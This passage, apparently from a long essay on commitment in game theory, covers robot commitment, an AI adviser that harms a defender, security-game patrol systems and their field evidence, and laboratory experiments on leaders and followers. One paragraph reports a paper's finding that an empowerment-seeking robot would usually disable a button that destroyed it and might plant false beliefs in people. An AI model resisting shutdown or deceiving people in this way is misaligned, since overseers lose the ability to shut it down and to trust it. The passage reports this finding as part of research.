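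The robot has an incentive to commit because it assumes that the person judges each option by the worst thing the robot could still do, given its commitments so far. With unlabelled buttons, either one might lead to the wrong task, so both look worthless and the person picks at random. A commitment rules out some of the bad possibilities and lets the person choose better. Heitzig and Potham say they adopt this assumption "not for realism" but for the incentive it creates. The example doesn't depend on it, since a person who thought each button equally likely to lead to either task would also have to guess.

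They also prove a more general result, their Proposition 1, for a robot that can commit at the start to any plan that doesn't involve randomizing. It assumes that:

- there is only one person;
- the person, apart from any fixed habits, chooses perfectly, and the robot fully maximizes its objective;
- commitments affect neither the person's habits nor which outcomes count as attaining their goals.

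It is then optimal for the robot to commit immediately to the best such plan. To see why, suppose the robot commits to exactly what it would have done without committing. The person could behave as before and get the same results, but knowing the plan may let them do better, so for every possible goal, their chance of attaining it is at least as high.

The proof relies on the robot's objective, which rises when the person is more likely to attain their goals. The leader in Conitzer's game has no such reason to make its behaviour predictable, and it benefits from hiding the result of its random draw. The assumption of a single person also matters, because knowing the robot's plan could help one person thwart another.

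In a later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham replace the worst-case belief with the milder assumption that the person gives some positive probability to every action the robot hasn't ruled out. Committing is still at least as good as not committing, and usually better. The robot's model of people allows them to adapt to the robot's past actions, but doesn't assume that they best-respond to a plan they can't see.

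In the same paper, a robot can commit to asking for confirmation by choosing how many times a person must give the same order before it obeys. Suppose the person picks the wrong option 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching a goal by 1%. If the robot obeys the first order, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. If it waits for one confirmation, and starts again when the two orders conflict, that chance rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because the extra delay outweighs the reduction in errors.

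Some of the robot's other choices are less obviously good for people. Heitzig and Potham find that it would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would normally leave a pause button working, unless it expected people to use the button too often or to lose too much power while it was paused. They also think it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain their goals.

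### An adviser that cannot commit to silence

An AI that wants to help someone can harm them if it cannot commit. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows this with games between a defender and an attacker. The AI shares the defender's objective and knows something that neither the defender nor the attacker knows. The attacker knows that the AI is present and what its objective is.

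In the first game, the AI can advise the defender privately. There are two equally likely states of the world, and the defender can guess which is the true one or decline to guess. The attacker chooses L or R at the same time. The defender's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Guess correctly** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Decline to guess** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Guess wrongly** | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

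Without the AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines to guess. The attacker's best response is R, and the defender gets 3. With the AI, the defender can always guess correctly, which is worth one more unit whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects the defender to guess and plays L, so the defender gets only 2.

The first two rows are Conitzer's two-by-two game with 1 added to the defender's payoffs. Telling the defender the truth is U, the dominant row, and staying silent is D. The AI would like the attacker to believe that it will stay silent, but it would always gain by speaking. If it could commit to silence, the defender would get 3 again. If it could commit to telling the defender the truth half the time, at random and without the attacker seeing the choice, its knowledge would become an advantage, because the defender would get 3.5 on average, assuming that the attacker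 breaks ties in the defender's favour.

In the second game, the AI can only make public statements, which everyone can verify. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses how hard to attack. The defender's payoff again comes first:

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
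| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so it makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the AI, a strong defender gets 3, because the AI reveals the defender's strength and this prevents an attack. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. On average, the defender gets (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5 with the AI, compared with 2 without it.

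Mattsson and colleagues note that if the AI committed to saying nothing, both games would have the same outcome as without it. They contrast their assumption with Bayesian persuasion, where the sender can commit to a rule for what to reveal. With that ability, the AI could do better than silence in the second game too. Suppose it commits to sending a reassuring signal for 80% of strong defenders and 40% of weak ones, and the attacker knows these rates. After the signal, the defender is strong with probability two-thirds, and the attacker is indifferent between not attacking and a minor attack. Without the signal, the defender is weak with probability three-quarters, and the attacker is indifferent between a minor attack and a major one. If the attacker breaks both ties in the defender's favour, the defender averages 2.6. The attacker averages 1.5, the same as it would without the AI.

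## Security games: committing to a patrol that an attacker can observe

A security force rarely has enough guards to protect every target at once. If it guards the same places every day, anyone who watches for a while can learn which targets are exposed. If it places its guards at random, a watcher can learn only how often it guards each target. A security game is a leader–follower game in which the defender commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the attacker then picks a target.

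### The model

The definition in Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, has a set of targets and a limited number of guards. A target counts as covered if at least one guard is there when the attack comes, and extra guards make no difference. The defender's mixed commitment gives each target i a coverage probability cᵢ. Each player has one payoff for an attack on target i if it is covered and another if it is not. The attacker's expected payoff from attacking target i is

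cᵢ × (payoff if covered) + (1 − cᵢ) × (payoff if uncovered),

and the defender's has the same form. The attacker knows the coverage probabilities but not where the guards are on the day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff.

In the model, covering a target makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker. The game does not have to be zero-sum, because an attacker may care about propaganda value or the cost of mounting the attack, which may matter little to the defender. Both sides can even gain if the attacker switches from a heavily guarded, sensitive target to an exposed one that the defender hardly values.

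The defender has to estimate the attacker's payoffs, which is difficult, and an attacker may have reason to fake them. The attacker does not need to know the defender's payoffs, because it can see the coverage. Simultaneous play assumes that the attacker can work out the coverage from those payoffs, which Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice.

### One guard and two targets

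Suppose the defender has one guard and two targets, with these payoffs:

| Target | Attacker, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Defender, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | −1 | −5 | 0 |

The attacker would rather hit A, but the defender has more to lose at B. If the guard is at A with probability c and at B otherwise, the attacker expects 3(1 − c) − c = 3 − 4c from A and c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 from B. These are equal when c is two-thirds. The defender loses 2(1 − c) on average if the attacker hits A and 5c if the attacker hits B.

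| Coverage of A | Attacker's payoff at A | Attacker's payoff at B | Target attacked | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | A | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.32 | A | 0.68 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | A or B | 0.67 or 3.33 |
| 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.34 | B | 3.35 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | B | 5 |

The defender's best commitment is to cover A two-thirds of the time, assuming that the attacker breaks the tie by attacking A. The defender then loses 0.67 on average. To avoid relying on the tie-break, the defender can cover A 66% of the time instead. The attacker then strictly prefers A, and the defender's loss rises by only about 0.01. If the attacker might pass up as much as 0.1 of its payoff, the defender would keep the coverage of A below 65% and lose about 0.70.

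As Bulinski and colleagues note, the defender may be unable to make such small adjustments if there are limits on which patrols are feasible.

If the players choose simultaneously, the attacker cannot always attack the same target, because the defender would always guard it and the attacker would then do better at the other. In the only Nash equilibrium, the guard is at A two-thirds of the time and the attacker chooses A with probability 5/7. The defender is willing to randomize because the guard reduces its expected loss by the same amount at either target (2 × 5/7 = 5 × 2/7). Its average loss is 10/7, or about 1.43.

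Commitment therefore cuts the defender's loss by more than half without any change in coverage. The whole gain comes from the attacker choosing A every time. The defender must keep to its probabilities even though it knows the attacker will choose A. It could prevent that attack by sending the guard to A, but an attacker who expected this would attack B.

### If the attacker may not be watching

The best commitment and the Nash equilibrium use the same coverage in this example because of a more general result. In the full model, each guard follows a schedule, which is a set of targets that one guard can cover together, such as an outward and a return flight. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's best commitment is always also a Nash equilibrium strategy if two conditions hold:

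- The attacker attacks only one target.
- Any guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any smaller set of them.

The proof shows that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. Suppose the best commitment left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could then increase coverage of all the targets the attacker most prefers until each was worth only slightly more than the minimum to the attacker, while keeping every other target at or below it. The attacker would still choose among the same targets, but each would be better guarded, so the original commitment was not the best. The condition on schedules ensures that the defender can reduce coverage of one target without affecting the others.

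A defender who doubts that the attacker is watching can still use the best commitment if it is also a Nash strategy. In the example, the defender loses 1.43 instead of 0.67 to an attacker who has not watched, but no other coverage would do better against that attacker's equilibrium strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues also study a game in which the attacker observes the coverage with some probability, and show that the same commitment remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that probability is. They also prove that the defender cannot pick the wrong equilibrium, because any of its Nash strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's. The result assumes that an attacker who cannot see the coverage plays an equilibrium strategy, and the defender would lose 3.33 to one who always chose B.

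The condition on schedules holds at an airport where each police unit covers one terminal or road at a time. It fails for air marshals, who must fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but the marshal would have to be bound not to intervene in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe this.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together:

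| Target | Attacker, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Defender, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| **2** | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| **3 or 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker never wants to attack 3 or 4, so without commitment the guard stays at 1 and 2. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. The defender's best commitment is to send the guard to 3 and 4 half the time, even though nobody would attack them. This makes targets 1 and 2 equally attractive to the attacker, and if the attacker picks target 1, the defender gets 9.5. If the guard could also cover target 2 alone, the defender could cover 2 all the time and 1 two-thirds of the time, and get 9.67. The theorem would then apply again.

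Such cases seem uncommon when there is a single attack. For each of many settings, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. With schedules of two or three targets, generally fewer than 6% of games had a best commitment that was not a Nash strategy, and the share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew.

The exceptions are much more common if the attacker can hit several targets at once. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker makes two attacks on three targets, and the defender has one guard. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked while uncovered and 10 if it is attacked while covered. For each of the other two targets, the defender loses 3 if it is attacked while uncovered and nothing if it is covered. A defender who can commit covers target 1 two-thirds of the time, which diverts both attacks to the other targets and limits the loss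 to 5 on average. A defender who can't commit never covers target 1, because a guard there reduces the loss from an attack by only 1. The attacker then always hits target 1, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. If the defender is unsure whether such an attacker is watching, no strategy suits both cases.

### Airports, flights and ports

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program based on a security game, in August 2007. It schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs in the eight terminals. The game includes several types of attacker, and the developers set its payoffs by interviewing security experts. ARMOR solves the game and draws each day's schedule at random from the resulting probabilities.

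*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) sets out the evidence for ARMOR. In the model, three dog units with ARMOR's schedule protect the airport better than six units that choose terminals with equal probability. The defender's payoff also changes little if the attacker breaks ties at random or against the defender. Both results assume the model describes attackers correctly. ARMOR's schedules also did better than uniform random ones in laboratory experiments with people as attackers.

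The evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, officers at the checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, but Taylor and colleagues give no comparable figure from before ARMOR. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) write in *AI for Social Impact* that police saw a significant increase in firearm and drug seizures after the system was introduced. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the schedule was not the only thing that changed. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and rotated it in a fixed order that an observer could learn. Under ARMOR they moved checkpoints during the day, but a larger budget also let them run several at once. More checkpoints would probably have found more weapons under any schedule.

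There was no control group. Taylor and colleagues argue that switching such a system on and off to test it would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. They add that deterrence generally can't be measured directly, because nobody knows how many attacks would otherwise have happened. The police were satisfied enough to keep using ARMOR for another ten years.

Later systems have similar gaps in their evidence. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a scheduler called IRIS since 2009. Perrault and colleagues report that the Transportation Security Administration evaluated it independently and found it useful, but they give no figures. The US Coast Guard adopted a system called PROTECT for patrols in ports and around ferries. The Coast Guard's own before-and-after data showed that patrols became less predictable, and it reported more illicit activity in port even though it had added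 no resources. That increase could mean either that patrols were catching more offenders or that more offences were taking place.

### The Los Angeles Metro comparison

Kraus (2016), in *Human-Agent Decision-making*, considers the Los Angeles Metro's system the only one of these "truly evaluated in the field". The Metro had no ticket barriers, so officers checked fares. Fare evasion is common and much less dangerous than terrorism, which makes a controlled comparison possible.

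*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes the trial, which ran for 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day, two officers patrolled the 22 stations of the Blue Line for up to two hours. On 11 days they followed a schedule from the security game, and on the other 10 they followed one that chose each move with equal probability. The researchers did not tell the officers which type of schedule they were following. In earlier trials, arrests and emergencies had interrupted four schedules out of five, so the officers now carried a phone that could give them a new plan after they were delayed.

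| Average per 30 minutes | Security game | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Evaders caught | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Evaders caught per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Officers caught about 60% more evaders with the security game's schedules than with uniform random ones, a statistically significant difference. They could leave a schedule if they thought they would catch more elsewhere. They did this on eight of the ten days with uniform random schedules and never with the game's schedules, so the random schedules had the benefit of the officers' judgement.

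The last row of the table, calculated from the other two, shows that nearly all of the improvement came from checking more people, because the share of checked passengers caught without a valid ticket was almost the same. The security game took passenger numbers into account and sent officers to busier trains and stations. Delle Fave and colleagues did not have time to compare it with posting officers at the busiest places, which might have done as well until passengers learned where the officers were.

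The trial also did not test commitment. Delle Fave and colleagues point out that riders could not have learned the patrol probabilities from a couple of hours a day over 21 days. Because their model is zero-sum, the best commitment is also the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff, and this is what they tested. They suggest a controlled experiment, lasting perhaps a year, to find out whether riders respond to a commitment.

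*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports two further tests on the Metro. In a counter-terrorism exercise, 23 teams protected ten stations, first with schedules written by people and then with schedules from a security game. Observers rated security higher in the second round on 11 of 12 questions. The exercise compared the two kinds of schedule directly, but the teams had already practised by the second round, and the ratings measured how secure the stations seemed. In a two-day trial of patrols against crime, officers issued five citations and made two arrests, but there was nothing to compare these figures with.

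### Wildlife patrols

Rangers who protect wildlife have much more data than counter-terrorism police, because poachers leave snares behind. A system called PAWS uses past patrol records to predict where poachers will strike and then plans patrols. It learns from the data how poachers react to patrols, rather than assuming that they best-respond.

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes field tests of the predictions in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The researchers chose rarely patrolled areas that the model rated as high, medium or low risk, and did not tell the rangers the ratings. In the first Cambodian test, which used squares one kilometre across, rangers found poaching activity in 14 of 42 high-risk squares, 5 of 40 medium-risk squares and none of 36 low-risk squares. In the second Ugandan test, they found it in 17 of 36 high-risk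 areas, 7 of 34 medium-risk areas and 1 of 13 low-risk areas.

These comparisons are good evidence that the system can predict where rangers will find snares. They do not show whether committing to a patrol changes what poachers do, because the tests compared areas with different predicted risks rather than different ways of patrolling.

The rangers in Cambodia also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and the sanctuary had more than doubled its number of rangers since 2016. A trial in China shows how unreliable such comparisons can be. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) reports that rangers found 22 snares in two days on routes chosen with a predictive model, but only 7 in 34 patrol shifts over the following months. The rangers attributed the low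 number mainly to a national crackdown on poaching. Neither period had a control group.

Drones add another kind of commitment. Perrault and colleagues describe a model in which a drone that spots a poacher can flash a light to warn that rangers are coming. In the best scheme, it always flashes when a ranger is near and sometimes when none is. This works like the prosecutor's investigation in the previous section. If a ranger is near 30% of the time and poachers flee whenever they think the chance of a ranger is at least 50%, the drone can flash 60% of the time and every flash will drive them off. If it flashed more often, they would ignore it. The evidence for this scheme comes from simulations.

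In 2020, Perrault and colleagues reported that IRIS was still in use and that developers were integrating PAWS into SMART, a patrol-recording tool used in more than 800 protected areas. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) replaces simpler ways of predicting poaching with a diffusion model, a type of AI model often used to generate images, because it can represent more complicated patterns of behaviour. The researchers tested it on synthetic data and real poaching records, but did not try it on actual patrols.

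### What kind of power a patrol gives

In the example with targets A and B, commitment raises the probability of an attack on A from 5/7 under simultaneous play to 1. By Dahl's measure, this gives the defender power of 2/7 over the attacker's choice. The attacker's aims do not change, and its expected payoff is one-third with or without commitment. Compared with having no guard, the defender has no power over the choice of target, since the attacker would choose A anyway. The guard helps only by sometimes being at A when the attack comes.

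Commitment benefits the defender by shifting harm from B to A. Compared with simultaneous play, the average loss falls from 0.95 to zero at B and rises from 0.48 to 0.67 at A. This is an improvement by the defender's valuation, which people at A may not share.

Harm can also move to places that the defender does not count. Suppose a third target, C, lies outside the defender's area and is always unguarded, and the attacker gains 0.5 by attacking it. If the defender covers A between 62.5% and 75% of the time, C becomes the attacker's best choice. The defender then suffers no attacks, and the patrol would look like a complete success in its records. Whether total harm has fallen depends on how much an attack on C harms the people there.

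To deter the attacker entirely, the defender would have to make every target worth less than zero to the attacker. With only A and B, that would require coverage of more than 75% at A and more than 50% at B. One guard cannot provide that much, so the defender can choose where the attack happens but cannot prevent it.

None of the field tests described here measured displacement. The Metro trial counted evaders caught on one line and would not have detected riders who avoided the patrols by travelling at other times. The patrol-planning model in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* rules out displacement by assuming a separate poacher in each square, who decides only whether to set snares there. The model also scores patrols by the number of attacks they detect, so a patrol that deterred all poaching would score zero.

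## Whether people best-respond to a committed leader

The results so far depend on the follower always picking the option with the highest payoff. Researchers can test whether people do this in laboratory experiments, because they set the payoffs and pay participants accordingly. They therefore know the follower's material best response, the choice that earns the most money.

### Leaders and followers in experimental markets

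*Stackelberg beats Cournot* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2001) compares markets with a leader to markets in which both firms choose their output at the same time. The price was 30 minus total output, and each unit cost 6 to make. In theory, firms that choose simultaneously each produce 8 units and earn 64. A leader should produce 12 and earn 72, while its follower produces 6 and earns 36.

In 220 pairings of strangers, leaders produced 10.19 units on average and followers 8.32. The best response to 10.19 is about 6.9, so followers produced roughly 1.4 units too many. At these average outputs, a leader would earn about 56 and a follower about 46, both less than under simultaneous choice. Customers gained because total output was 18.5 units, compared with 16.1 under simultaneous choice.

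Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, also let people choose when to move. Each firm could commit to an output in the first period, without knowing whether its rival was doing the same, or wait and see what its rival had done. The theory they tested predicts that one firm will lead and the other follow. Thirty students played 30 rounds with outputs from 3 to 15, and another 40 played ten rounds with only three outputs (6, 8 and 12). The Stackelberg outcome occurred in about 5% of cases in both versions. The simultaneous-choice outcome was more common, at 14% in the larger game and 45% in the smaller one.

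In the larger game, committing to 12 units earned 32.5 on average, compared with 59.4 for committing to 8, partly because both firms sometimes committed at once and partly because followers did not give way. Only 53 of 543 commitments were to 12 units. One student committed to 12 in many early rounds but chose 8 in each of the last ten.

Followers also moved further from their best response as they gained experience. The best response was to cut output by half a unit for each unit the leader added. Followers cut it by about 0.15 units in the first 15 rounds, but raised it by 0.44 units in the last 15.

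The smaller game makes it possible to tell this behaviour apart from carelessness. These are the followers' responses to leaders who committed to 8 or 12 units:

| Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 80 | 60 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 | 41 |
| 8 | 12 | 32 | 48 | 1 |
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 | 10 |
| 12 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 14 |
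| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Whether the leader produces 8 or 12, a follower who makes its second-best choice earns 4 less than it could. Followers made that choice in 3 of 45 cases when the leader produced 8, and in 14 of 27 when it produced 12. If these were only mistakes, and followers made fewer mistakes when they had more to lose, the two rates should be similar. But the choices affect the leader differently. Producing 8 against a leader's 12 lowers the payoff of a leader who is far ahead by 24, whereas producing 6 against a leader's 8 raises the leader's payoff by 16. Departures from the best response to 12 also rose from 6 of 12 in the first five rounds to 11 of 15 in the last five. The numbers are small and include repeated choices by the same people, but they suggest that followers were punishing the leader.

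Followers in the smaller game were less willing to reward restraint. When the leader committed to 6 units, the follower could have also produced 6, giving each firm a profit of 72. In 19 of 22 cases, the follower produced 8 instead, which raised its own profit to 80 and cut the leader's to 60.

Price competition removes much of the conflict over leadership, because both firms can gain when one leads. Fonseca (2019) tested a market of this kind in which one firm had lower costs. The predicted leader–follower outcome gave both firms higher profits than simultaneous choice and also minimized the difference between their profits. Depending on the treatment, 40% to 57% of observations fitted equilibrium play. These rates are what one would expect if people resist leadership mainly when it makes them earn less than the other firm, although they are not directly comparable with the 5% in the quantity-setting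 experiments.

### Paying to see the leader's choice

According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of observing the leader's move can eliminate the leader's advantage. Morgan and Várdy had already tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2004, in which followers could pay to see the move. Leaders kept most of their advantage when the cost was low but lost it when the cost was high. Followers looked less often as the cost rose, rather than stopping as soon as there was any cost.

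In this case, the followers' departure from the theory helps the leader. If enough followers look even though, in theory, they have no reason to, the leader has a reason to choose a move with their response in mind. The leader also had an advantage in laboratory tests of a game like Bagwell's, in which the follower sometimes misreads the leader's choice. With practice, people came close to Stackelberg's outcome despite the misreadings.

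### Refusing an unequal offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The proposer is a leader because it cannot change its offer. The responder's material best response is to accept any positive amount.

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first experiment with this game in 1982, and many others have followed. Proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders refuse about half of the offers below 20%. Someone who refuses $1 out of $10 gives up $1 to deprive the proposer of $9. This is hard to explain as a miscalculation, because the responder has only two options and knows what each one pays.

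Refusals also change which offer earns a selfish proposer the most. If responders refuse half of all $2 offers, those offers earn the proposer $4 on average, while an even split that nobody refuses earns $5.

Programs that bargain according to equilibrium theory run into the same problem. Kraus describes one that made very selfish offers in the last round, and people refused most of them. It earned less than people did in the same game. Another program, which had learned from data what offers people make and accept, earned more than both. In a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, an equilibrium-playing program never changed its proposal. The people negotiating with it became frustrated, and the talks often ended without an agreement.

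### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A leader can also make unequal demands by following a rule over many rounds. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. Under an extortionate rule, the leader gains more than the follower from any cooperation, yet the follower still does best by cooperating every time.

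Take the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for its partner. This extortionate rule depends only on the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the leader cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 |
| Only the leader cooperated | 0 |
| Only the follower cooperated | 7/13 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Let a be the long-run share of rounds in which both cooperate, b the share in which only the leader does, and c the share in which only the follower does. The leader cooperates in a + b of all rounds. According to the rule, it cooperates after 9/13 of the first kind of round and 7/13 of the third, so

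a + b = 9a/13 + 7c/13, which simplifies to 7c = 4a + 13b.

Compared with mutual defection, the leader gains 2a − b + 4c per round on average and the follower gains 2a + 4b − c. Subtracting three times the follower's gain from the leader's leaves 7c − 4a − 13b, which is zero, so the leader's average gain is always three times the follower's.

If the follower always defects, the leader soon does too, and each gets 1. If the follower always cooperates, the leader cooperates in 7/11 of rounds, giving the leader 3.73 and the follower 1.91. The follower can raise its own payoff only by raising the leader's by three times as much. But the leader has to stick to its rule, even though it could get 5 by always defecting against a follower that always cooperates.

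A generous rule also rewards cooperation, but the leader takes most of the loss when cooperation fails. In one version, the leader always cooperates after the follower has cooperated. It cooperates with probability 2/11 if only the leader cooperated in the previous round, and 4/11 if both defected. Both players get 3 per round if the follower always cooperates, and the follower gets 2.23 if it always defects. The follower therefore gains 0.77 per round by always cooperating instead of always defecting, slightly less than the 0.91 it gains against the extortionate rule.

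In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested these two rules and a milder version of each. Sixty biology students played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing their opponent was a program. Each payoff unit was worth 10 cents.

| Program's rule | Program's long-run payoff per round if the person always cooperates | Actual payoff per round |
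|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 30.0 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 30.0 cents | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, as was mathematically guaranteed, but less than the generous programs did. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs and 68% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous one. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that cooperating 10 percentage points less often against the strongly extortionate program cost a person 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents.

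Random rules are hard to learn in 60 rounds, so some people may not have realized that cooperating earned them more. But the generous rules were just as complicated and gave people no more reason to cooperate. More than half of the participants also said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) assigned 256 students to eight groups of 32. Each group played against either the strongly extortionate or the strongly generous rule for 60 or 500 rounds, and half of the groups knew that they were playing against a computer.

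The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when people played 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. It then averaged 2.94 per round, and the generous program averaged 2.26. People cooperated about equally often with both, in 68% and 65% of rounds. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation. When people played 60 rounds and knew they were playing a computer, the two programs did equally well. When people did not know, the generous program did better, by more over 500 rounds than over 60.

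A lack of practice therefore can't be the whole explanation, since 500 rounds did not help an extortioner that people might have taken for a person. Resentment of unfair people can't be the whole explanation either, since 60 rounds against a known computer were not enough. Knowing that the other player was a computer may have both made the unequal payoffs less objectionable and helped people realize that its rule would not change.

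People who try to extort one another have had mixed success. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), pairs of people played 49 rounds, and in some groups a player could win a €10 bonus for finishing ahead. Extortionate players finished ahead, but their partners often defected in response. As a result, the extortionate players earned less than generous players in other pairs unless the bonus was included.

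An outside source of power can make extortion profitable. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one player in a group could have another member replaced. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents per round and their partners earned 16.1, while the other players with this power and their partners both earned 22.1. Resisting extortion was riskier for partners who could be replaced. Players chose whether to extort, so the extortioners may have differed from the others in other ways too.

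D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, attempts at extortion caused cooperation to break down.

### Human attackers in security games

Security researchers have mostly treated departures from the best response as errors. Their usual model is quantal response, in which an attacker who expects a payoff Uⱼ from target j chooses it with probability

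exp(λUⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ),

where the sum runs over all the targets. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ increases, the attacker comes closer to always picking the best target. The odds between any two targets depend only on λ and the difference between their payoffs.

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010), Pita, Jain and colleagues tested several ways of planning for human error in games based on Los Angeles International Airport. The attackers were 218 people, who played 2,960 games in total. The best plans allowed both for attackers who choose a slightly inferior target and for "anchoring", a tendency to see probabilities as more equal than they are. These plans gave the defender significantly higher payoffs than plans that assumed a perfect best response.

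*Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in which people chose targets in an online game. Quantal response predicted their choices better than perfect rationality, and plans based on it gave the defender higher payoffs than an earlier method by Pita and colleagues. Pita, John and colleagues responded in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* with a method that doesn't need to predict people's errors. When an attacker deviates from the best response, the method limits the defender's loss according to how much the attacker gives up.

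The earlier example with one guard and two targets shows why the defender should plan for the attacker's errors. Covering target A 66% of the time works well against a perfect attacker, but it makes the two targets worth almost the same to the attacker. A quantal attacker with λ = 1 therefore chooses B 49% of the time, and the defender's average loss rises from 0.68 to 1.96.

The defender's best coverage of A against this quantal attacker is about 41%, which makes B much less attractive. If the attacker anchors, the defender should raise coverage of A instead of lowering it. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) describes a version of anchoring in which the attacker's estimate of each probability lies partway between the truth and an equal split. If the estimate is exactly halfway, the attacker sees 83% coverage of A as 66.5% and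 still attacks A.

| Coverage of A | Defender's loss: perfect best response | Quantal response, λ = 1 | Anchoring halfway to an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 66% | 0.68 | 1.96 | 0.68 |
| 83% | 4.15 | 3.11 | 0.34 |

A defender who knows only that attackers make errors therefore can't tell whether to guard A more or less. Żychowski and Mańdziuk note that researchers don't agree on which model best describes human errors. People's choices may also change over time. Kar, Fang and colleagues found in *A Game of Thrones* that attackers in repeated games respond to whether their earlier attacks succeeded, which a single fixed λ doesn't capture.

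*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a quantal-response plan works when the defender has misjudged the attacker. The researchers simulated a defender placing decoys in a computer network and compared the quantal plan with the standard one, which assumes a perfect attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. The quantal plan did better in all 144 combinations of network, scoring method, assumed λ and true λ.

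Most of the advantage came from ties. In one 16-machine network, the standard plan left five machines equally attractive to the attacker. A quantal attacker divides its attacks equally among them, so the defender lost about half a point on an expected payoff of −76.9. Under a different scoring method, the plan left nine machines tied, and the defender lost about 17 points. Shifting the plan slightly to break a tie does not help, because a quantal attacker barely responds to slight differences, as the 66% plan in the guard example also shows.

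In these simulations, the quantal plan was slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against attackers who always or usually chose the single best target. Rahman and colleagues did not test the plan on people.

### Mistakes or wider aims

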